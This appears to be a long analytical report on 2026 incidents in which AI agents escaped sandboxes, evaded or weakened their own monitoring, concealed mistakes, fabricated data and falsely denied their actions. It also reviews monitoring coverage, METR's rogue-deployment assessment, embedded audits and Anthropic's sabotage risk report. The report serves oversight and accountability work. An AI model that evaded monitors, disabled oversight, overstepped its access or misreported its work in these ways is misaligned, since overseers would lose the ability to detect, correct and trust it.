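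The test conditions could make the rates too high or too low. The models were told to hack something and ran without their usual filters, so ordinary use probably produces fewer such incidents. But because the models were trying to finish an assigned task, their behaviour provides little evidence about how often a model with harmful aims of its own would act on them, or how well it would hide the attempt.

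### California's lawsuit

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI failed to adequately secure and monitor its tests, and that this created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, despite assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. No court has yet tried these allegations.

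OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned activity, and objected that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The Anthropic, Google and Meta cases partly support that objection. However, those models mostly used connections that someone had left open, while OpenAI's agents broke through its isolation after staff had already investigated warnings. Similar failures at other companies also don't show whether OpenAI responded properly to its own alerts.

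Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". How serious that number is depends on what counts as an incident. AISI's test alone could add 1, 10 or 19 to such a total, depending on whether one counts evaluations, runs or actions.

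## What monitoring of internal use has found

Most of the incidents of summer 2026 happened in hacking tests, where someone had told the agents to attack something. Developers also routinely use agents for ordinary work, and monitoring that work gives a different kind of evidence because nobody has designed the tasks to elicit misbehavior. The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's account of its own monitors.

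### The record up to March 2026

*How we monitor internal coding agents*, which an OpenAI researcher posted in March 2026, said that the company was monitoring 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It read everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, and passed the more severe cases to people within 30 minutes.

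According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had by then run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of an agent's work. About 1,000 conversations, or at most about 1 in 10,000, set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

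The agents disguised commands to get past monitors, called other copies of themselves to get round restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. A few tried to manipulate users. One agent that had received the same trivial question hundreds of times began replying with instructions to delete a folder of access keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while one commenter thought the model was trying to make the questions stop, and the monitor's record doesn't show which explanation, if either, is right.

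The researcher added that OpenAI had not yet detected any real-world sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). OpenAI's earlier post, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. In it, the company wrote that it had no evidence that deployed frontier models could suddenly start scheming in significantly harmful ways.

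How reassuring this is depends on what share of scheming cases the monitor catches, which nobody knows. If it caught every case, finding none in 10 million trajectories would put the true rate below about 3 in 10 million, with 95 per cent confidence. If it caught only 1 case in 100, because a scheming model would try to hide, the limit would be 100 times higher, and the result would be compatible with up to about 300 undetected cases.

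OpenAI's main evidence of the monitor's recall was that it had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. A commenter on the post objected that this is a weak test, since employees report only what they notice. The researcher replied that models seemed unable to control their chain of thought, so monitors would probably see a model planning to evade them. That argument was reasonable in March but is weaker now. OpenAI wrote in its October account of its monitoring that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals.

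Another commenter worried that a scheming model would not report itself if the same model served as the monitor. OpenAI partly deals with this by having several monitors, including older models, check each trajectory.

The coverage figure also needs some caution. The missing 0.1 per cent came mostly from bespoke or local set-ups, so it was not a random sample of the company's work. The gap was probably much larger later in the year. Diario TI reports that, according to METR and Redwood Research, about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic that OpenAI should have monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The March figure may have been correct when OpenAI published it, but the later gap shows that a developer can believe its coverage is nearly complete when it isn't.

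### Concealment and scheming

In September OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour from roughly six months of training and evaluation, according to Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data*. During development, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote hidden notes telling itself to conceal mistakes from users and make up missing data. Another model used a leaked access key without permission, then invented the figures it had failed to find. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had the right answer to a question but no web page to cite, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that.

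These reports do not directly contradict the March statement, which concerned internal coding work. The models also seem to have been trying to look successful and get their work accepted, which is different from pursuing a secret agenda. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* similarly says that the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins do not show independent malicious intent.

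But concealment is half of OpenAI's definition of scheming. In its 2025 research, the company used covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information, as a stand-in for scheming. Notes instructing a model to hide its mistakes fit that description well. So whether OpenAI has now seen scheming depends on whether the word requires a goal beyond the assigned task.

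Some critics take little comfort from that distinction. thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praised OpenAI in July for pausing a misbehaving internal model and called control a good additional layer of defence. He also argued that a model which gets round its restrictions to finish a task, against what its user wants, shows the most classic alignment failure. On this view, an agent that will do anything to complete a task becomes dangerous once it is capable, even without a hidden agenda.

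OpenAI's tone has also changed. In an interview that thezvi quotes, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". In September the company wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### What changed after July, and what it cost

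The July intrusion exposed gaps in what OpenAI monitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, extended monitoring of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol to all evaluations with tools and all reinforcement learning with tools, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. For Astra, it extended monitoring to all use with tools.

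By the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring every such run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra, along with all internal Codex traffic, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It claimed to monitor "most" workloads for models above GPT-5.5 Thinking. Sol is probably in the second group, so some work covered by the August rule may still have been unmonitored ten weeks later. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

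OpenAI also required stronger sandboxes for model-written code, redesigned its networks so that one compromised service would not open a route to the internet, and stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training. It set up alerts on frontier training to reach staff at any hour, but keeps paging off for internal Codex traffic. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. After its own incidents, Anthropic similarly tightened isolation, widened monitoring and paused some of its training.

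According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", because it had also found that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. This makes a before-and-after comparison harder, because the safeguards became stronger while the models became more capable, and either could change the number of incidents.

The best-known estimate of the compute needed for monitoring is OpenAI's, which is that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, not of the company's total computing. Inference is the computing a model uses to produce output, as opposed to learning. A spokesperson told The Register that this compute use reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If monitored work made up half of a company's inference, monitoring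 would take 10 per cent of its inference compute and a smaller share of its total computing.

The estimate dates from August, and OpenAI has widened its monitoring since, so the total cost has probably risen even if the percentage hasn't. One reason is that the most sensitive traffic gets more intensive review. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, frontier training and internal Codex traffic skip the lighter probes that screen other work and go straight to a reviewer model. This takes more computing, but it prevents a blind spot in the probes from hiding an agent there.

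OpenAI's safeguards delayed work as well as using computing power. Right after the July intrusion, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI gives no figure for these delays, which may have been a greater burden than the monitoring.

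### The September escape

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post when it got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* adds that the run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

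In the July intrusion, by comparison, agents regained internet access early on 8 July, and the alert that led to containment came on 19 July.

| | July evaluation | September training run |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for misaligned behaviour | Absent | Running |
| Isolation from the internet | Failed | Failed |
| Internet access to alert | 11.5 days | About 15 minutes |
| Alert to stopping the work | 5.5 hours until staff began | A little over 2 hours |
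| Internet access to stopping the work | 11.7 days | About 2.5 hours |

Detection was about 1,100 times faster in September than in July, but the agent's time at large fell by a factor of only about 110 because the response improved much less. After the alert, staff stopped the work in less than half the time they had taken in July. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts applied here, the run lasted well over an hour longer than it should have.

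After the escape, OpenAI revised its procedures for intervening. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to its model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model stops producing output at most 35 seconds after the instruction to stop a job. If Control Room fails, every request to a model is refused, so work stops instead of continuing unsupervised. The 35 seconds don't include the time a person or monitoring system takes to decide to intervene. If staff spent most of those two hours in September deciding what to do, a faster shutdown would have saved little time.

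One case before and one after is weak evidence that the new monitoring works in general. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the cases differed in other ways. In July, hundreds of agents were taking a hacking test with no monitor for misaligned behaviour, while in September one agent was in frontier training, where OpenAI watches most closely. The comparison mostly shows that having a monitor is much better than not having one. It is weaker evidence of how quickly OpenAI would notice an escape in a part of the company where alerts wait for working hours.

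The 15-minute figure also comes from one of the better results in a group of related failures. OpenAI found other agents that had reached outside services by similar means in September, and the monitoring had not flagged all of them as severely as the company expected. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for was treated as a sign that it had not reached the outside service, when it had. An average over the whole group would be more informative, and it might be much longer.

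Isolation failed both times, the second time a month after OpenAI had announced stronger network controls. In terms of the four-step chain, the September incident is evidence that detection had improved and response had improved somewhat, but there is no sign that prevention had. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which should stop this kind of access. It also paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, and decided not to resume training the model involved.

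### The October monitoring incidents

In early October, two OpenAI agents weakened parts of the company's monitoring during routine engineering work, and one falsely denied doing so. OpenAI did not give either incident its highest severity rating, and no automatic system stopped either agent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). The company has also seen several related cases.

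These incidents matter more for what they imply about detection than for any direct harm. When a model misbehaves by weakening its monitor, the same thing can cause both the attempt and the failure to detect it, so the monitor's average recall is a poor guide to how likely it is to catch such attempts.

OpenAI responded by updating its mandatory automated reviewer for all internal Codex use to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work and to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this requirement. These changes are sensible because they give agents fewer chances to decide whether monitoring applies.

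OpenAI doesn't know why the agents acted as they did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company's finding that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One possibility is that the models don't understand why monitoring is important. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence. The more worrying possibility is that the models tend to avoid monitoring and look for excuses to do so.

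The two explanations need different fixes. Clearer instructions and training might correct a misunderstanding, but a model inclined to avoid monitoring could learn to follow the clearer instruction and still avoid monitoring for another stated reason. OpenAI plans to test the models on matched pairs of tasks, rerun the agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and study their internal activity. The matched pairs could help distinguish the explanations. If agents removed a monitor much more readily than an equally inconvenient piece of ordinary code, over-persistence alone would not explain the difference.

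### Counting what monitors find

Better detection would lengthen the list of known incidents even if models were becoming safer, so the list's growth does not by itself show that they are becoming less safe. Suppose that agents seriously misbehave in 100 sessions a month, and that the monitor covers 60 per cent of sessions and catches half of the bad ones it covers. The developer finds 30 cases. It then improves its models, so that only 60 sessions a month go wrong, and improves the monitor, so that it covers 95 per cent of sessions and catches 80 per cent of the bad ones it covers. The developer now finds about 46 cases, roughly half as many again as before, although misbehaviour has fallen by 40 per cent.

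Searches of old records have the same effect. OpenAI discovered the June break-in at Australia's Medicare portal only on 11 August, during a review of its models' activity. It has notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that got past security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. It expects the review to take months, so the number for spring and summer will keep rising long after summer ends.

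Outsiders also lack the totals needed to turn such counts into rates. The March record gave a rough number of monitored trajectories, but the six September reports are individual examples.

OpenAI acknowledges further limits in *How we measure alignment*. Its staff give new models different work, so a change in the number of flags may reflect the tasks rather than the model's behavior. Safeguards that block an agent's actions prevent harm, but they also keep OpenAI from seeing what the agent would have done next. Internal use reflects the habits of OpenAI's own researchers, so a model that causes no problems there may still cause them in other settings.

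OpenAI replayed the same recorded internal coding tasks with Sol and Astra, and Astra had about half as many flags. Using the same tasks removes the effect of changes in the work, but not the effect of differences in how well the monitor detects problems in each model. OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. If a monitor's recall fell from 80 to 40 per cent because a newer model's reasoning revealed less, the number of flags would halve with no change in behaviour.

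## Outside assessments and audits

Nearly all of these records come from the developers, who decide what to monitor, which cases count as serious and what to publish. Outside assessors can check some of those decisions. The broadest outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were running internally between 16 February and 16 March.

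### The Frontier Risk Report

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and published a joint report in May. It let the companies decide which of their non-public information it could disclose.

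Outside evaluators usually test one model shortly before its release. METR assessed the companies instead, so it could cover models that a developer uses internally and may never release. The main model in the July intrusion was one of these.

METR asked whether the companies' agents could start a rogue deployment, one that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Agents have the means if they are capable of the harmful actions, a motive if they might attempt them, and an opportunity if an attempt could get past the safeguards. In the four-step chain, motive corresponds to the chance of a harmful attempt, and means and opportunity together determine the other three factors.

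METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges to measure whether agents had the means to carry out a rogue deployment. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategy and predicting what an opponent would do. A rogue deployment needs both sets of skills. Getting copies of an agent to run is a software project with a clear test of success, but an agent hiding from a security team gets no such feedback until it is caught.

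The evidence on motive came mostly from real misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, the report includes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes and invented results. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes a case in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code to erase the evidence. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

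METR collected the incidents from published system cards, private reports by the companies and its own tests, so the total can't be converted into a rate. A company with better monitors would also have found more incidents to report. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, which makes the 44 cases harder to dismiss as products of an unrealistic test. But the finding about long-term power depends on the companies' ability to notice such behaviour, and an agent seeking power would have more reason to hide its behaviour than one cheating on a task.

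Opportunity depended heavily on whether monitors could read the agents' reasoning. METR concluded from information about the models' architecture that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which access to an agent's reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52 to 80 per cent. The companies' actual monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but METR found that the monitors varied in quality.

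A METR researcher also spent three weeks at Anthropic in March testing its monitoring of internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR thinks these would have been very hard for models of that period to exploit, because monitors would have read the models' plans.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

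Both of those limits assume that the company is looking for the problem or trying hard to stop it. In June, OpenAI staff saw agents misusing an internal service and let the run continue. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were not strictly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched them. But for more than 11 days, nobody at OpenAI appears to have known that they had regained internet access. Once staff began shutting down the runs, the agents apparently could not prevent it. This fits METR's conclusion, but also shows how much harm can occur before anyone makes a high-priority effort to stop the agents.

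METR warned that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It had apparently not published a second edition by early December, almost nine months after the first assessment ended. If the length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would have grown about three and a half times over that period. METR's reassuring finding about robustness is therefore weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

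### How much control the companies had

No company could veto METR's joint report. This was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit its reports for approval. But until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the pilot without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether any company besides the four named took part and left.

The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without mention. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

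METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It was fairly selective about which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

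The report does not compare companies, which makes it much less useful to anyone deciding which one to worry about. If a serious rogue deployment has a 1 per cent chance of starting at each of three companies and a 20 per cent chance at a fourth, the average is 5.75 per cent, which is far too high for three of them and far too low for the fourth. Knowing which company had the highest risk would help a regulator more than a very precise average.

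### Assessors inside the companies

According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's visit to Anthropic was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, and the six-day inquiry at OpenAI was the second. They argue that some faults are almost impossible to find from outside. METR called one of the faults it found at Anthropic "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Assessors on site can also follow up surprising findings, and they can work on the developer's own computers, which reduces the risk that sensitive code leaks.

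In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside team "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged that his company would also give outsiders employee-like access.

Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the four published their own accounts of the terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

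| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Planned length | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control measures | Four months, with six staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | — |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing about models that are only for internal use |
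| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | — | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim is similar to an OpenAI researcher's statement in March that the company had detected no real-world sabotage or scheming in its internal coding work. Until now, outsiders have had few ways to check that statement.

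METR's assessment should fill a gap left by the July inquiry, whose researchers could not query the main model. METR will be able to sample versions of the model saved at different points in training and choose what to investigate within the run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still depended on agreement about its scope when OpenAI announced the pilots.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least monitoring, model alignment, and the security controls and permissions that constrain internal agents. As announced, the four pilots mostly concern alignment, with some work on monitoring. None centres on sandboxes or permissions, even though OpenAI's isolation failed in July and September. The pilots could therefore produce good evidence about whether agents would attempt harm and whether someone would notice, but little evidence about whether the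 sandbox would contain them.

### What the OpenAI pilots leave out

Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessment teams and choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but critics who are not suing it made similar points. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to internal Slack messages.

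The rules for Apollo are the best documented. OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

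Who chooses the interviewees matters because a few people may know about a problem that nobody has written down. Suppose that 5 of 100 relevant employees know that a monitor often fails. If assessors choose 20 of the 100 at random, they have about a 68 per cent chance of speaking to at least one of the five. If the company chooses the 20, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent, and the assessors cannot tell what it is. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved, but this helps only if they know whom to ask for.

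Some of the work depends less on interviews. Apollo can run its own tests on a model without asking an employee how it behaves, and METR can search training records directly. The pilots should therefore be better at finding problems in the models than in how OpenAI manages them. thezvi makes the related criticism that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

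According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during Balesni's last week at the company. OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers over the sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, thezvi adds. Even if justified, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

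OpenAI correctly told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and said it expects to deepen these relationships over time. thezvi regards the pilots as valuable work with credible partners. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and employees can usually read internal messages and talk to colleagues without the company choosing which ones.

By December, researchers at Nightingale thought the restrictions might also prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive result would still be informative if Apollo used its right to explain what it could not check. But readers could easily misread it, because "we found no attempted subversion" can sound reassuring even when the assessors saw only an agreed set of models and periods.

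### Payment, publication and conflicts of interest

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its assessment. Tom's Guide notes that the firms were already commercial partners under a deal announced in December 2025, which includes a shared business group, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet. An assessor in this position risks losing much more than its audit fee if it publishes findings that end the relationship.

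Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. That would remove the developer's fee but not every source of pressure on the assessor. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but its public summary still went to Anthropic for review and possible edits before METR approved the final text. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report also shows that an unpaid assessor may hold back to protect its access.

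Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He compares the arrangement to contract work, since Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The work may be just as useful for safety, because those researchers can change the training, but the public should not treat it as an audit.

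Individual assessors may also hope to work for the companies they assess. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, compares the movement of outside experts into AI companies with the revolving door between regulators and industry. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of a US professor of economics or a related subject. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before assessors can join one of the developer's competitors, partly to protect trade secrets. They cite a one-year restriction on some senior US bank examiners. OpenAI's pilot protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and waiting periods.

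Even an assessor with no financial ties may be unable to show its evidence. In late 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (range about 1.3 to 3 times). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR disclosed that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Readers have METR's word for what those findings imply, but they can't check the inference.

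Assessors also need a way to escalate serious findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers make one senior employee formally accountable for responding, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. If that fails, they say, the assessor should be able to go to a government. They also recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, but quarterly reports are far too slow for urgent cases. AISI's security team noticed unsanctioned activity by AISI's agents on 28 July, but OpenAI writes that AISI told it on 3 August. OpenAI has since promised clearer procedures for notifying others of incidents during outside tests.

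### Binding rules and voluntary pledges

None of the embedded assessments so far appears to have been legally required. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent external audits but is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November pilots support its commitments under the accord. The company being assessed still largely chooses the assessors, scope and access.

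Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law. They must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. But complying with the law does not necessarily mean that a developer's safeguards are effective. A developer could describe a monitor accurately, operate it as described and pass a compliance audit, even if the monitor missed half of the harmful cases.

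The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. These tests could reveal a dangerous ability or tendency, but testing the model alone would not show whether internal alerts reach the right person outside working hours.

Voluntary audits are likely to miss the developers with the weakest safeguards, who have the most to lose from being audited. Charnock and colleagues add that an assessor's records might be disclosed in court, as happened when a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites scrutiny could therefore face legal risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. Legally requiring all developers to be audited would reduce that disadvantage. Google, which has an interest in how such a rule is written, called in June for government-overseen audits of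 frontier models.

### From finding to fix to retest

An audit lowers the risk only if assessors find a weakness, the developer repairs it, and the repair works. METR published a warning about rogue deployments in May, but OpenAI still ran a hacking evaluation in July with no monitor for misaligned behaviour.

Suppose that assessors find 60 per cent of a developer's serious weaknesses, that the developer tries to repair 80 per cent of those, and that half of the repairs work. The share of weaknesses removed is

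*0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24*

or 24 per cent. A developer that never checked its repairs might think it had removed 48 per cent. If assessors retest each repair, and the developer makes a second attempt at those that failed with the same chance of success, 75 per cent of repairs work and the share removed rises to 36 per cent. The retest in this example reduces the risk, but it also corrects the developer's belief about how much risk remains, which could matter more if that belief determines how much access agents get.

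Public reports of outside testing usually don't cover a retest after the developer has addressed a weakness. The clearest case concerns deliberate misuse, not loss of control. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours of expert testing. OpenAI announced that it had addressed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI was unable to verify the final version before release, so the evidence for the fix comes through OpenAI.

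METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring over the summer, and OpenAI has since reported much wider monitoring. METR's follow-up assessment could show whether the new system works, but its scope was still under discussion in November. METR's March visit to Anthropic produced public evidence of weaknesses, but no outside retest of the repairs appears to have been published.

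An upcoming audit can help by giving a developer a reason to check its own logs before the assessors arrive, as it did with Anthropic's January incident. This benefit is hard to measure because nobody knows what the company would have found without the audit. It is also likely to be smaller when assessors can request only records that the company has agreed to show.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations into the causes of serious incidents. The Decoder reports that METR also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. With that access, assessors could rerun an incident with one condition changed, which was not possible in the July inquiry at OpenAI. They could then use the same set-up to test the developer's fix.

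A fix that passes a retest may stop working within months, because developers frequently deploy new models internally, give agents more tools and alter their monitors. Charnock and colleagues therefore favour a continuous presence over periodic visits. This would place heavy demands on assessors, because few organisations can do the work, and METR alone has now assessed or agreed to assess several of the main developers. If all of them relied on METR's methods, a gap in those methods could leave the same weakness undetected at every company.

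A developer that finds and repairs weaknesses may still not delay or restrict a model when an assessment goes badly. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results of its alignment tests to decide whether a model is ready for release. Restricting internal use is a separate decision, and it may be more urgent for loss of control, because an agent can cause harm inside the company long before the company considers releasing it.

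## Developers' own risk reports and disclosures

Outside assessors often start from the developer's own argument that its models are safe enough. Anthropic published the first detailed argument of this kind in 2025, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on LessWrong, said this was the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the idea of a safety case comes from safety-critical industries.

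Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 applies the same approach to a more capable model. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model, on its own initiative, using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic concludes that the risk from Opus 4.6 is "very low but not negligible".

### The claims about Claude Opus 4.6

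Anthropic is mainly concerned about a model that has dangerous goals, pursues them consistently across many situations and hides them. It makes three claims against this possibility: its training is relatively unlikely to produce such a model, its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. Anthropic does not consider any of these claims sufficient alone.

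The claim about training relies partly on experience with earlier Claude models. Anthropic had seen no signs of such goals in them despite very wide use, and Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't use this argument for all future models, because it only works when a new model is similar to one with a good record. Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.5 score each reinforcement learning environment from 0 to 100 for incentives to seek power or influence the wider world. None scored above 18, although the scan failed to run on some environments.

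The tests did find that Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorised emails, collected authentication tokens aggressively and falsified the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic attributed most of this to eagerness to complete tasks, and judged that such failures were unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. That judgement has looked weaker since July, when OpenAI's agents took over production servers at another company, apparently to cheat on a test.

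Anthropic tested whether a model could hide its goals by trying its auditing methods on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. In one exercise, an automated audit found the planted behaviour in 7 of 10 models. One of the three behaviours it missed was passive underperformance on research, which is among the kinds of sabotage that most concern Anthropic. Anthropic made an extensive effort to hide the behaviour in only one of its exercises.

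Anthropic also used SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 per cent of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. If a plan required three successes, and they were independent, it would work about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.18³). This is good evidence that a model at this level would fail at long, complicated plans, but much weaker evidence that it would fail at a plan requiring only one success.

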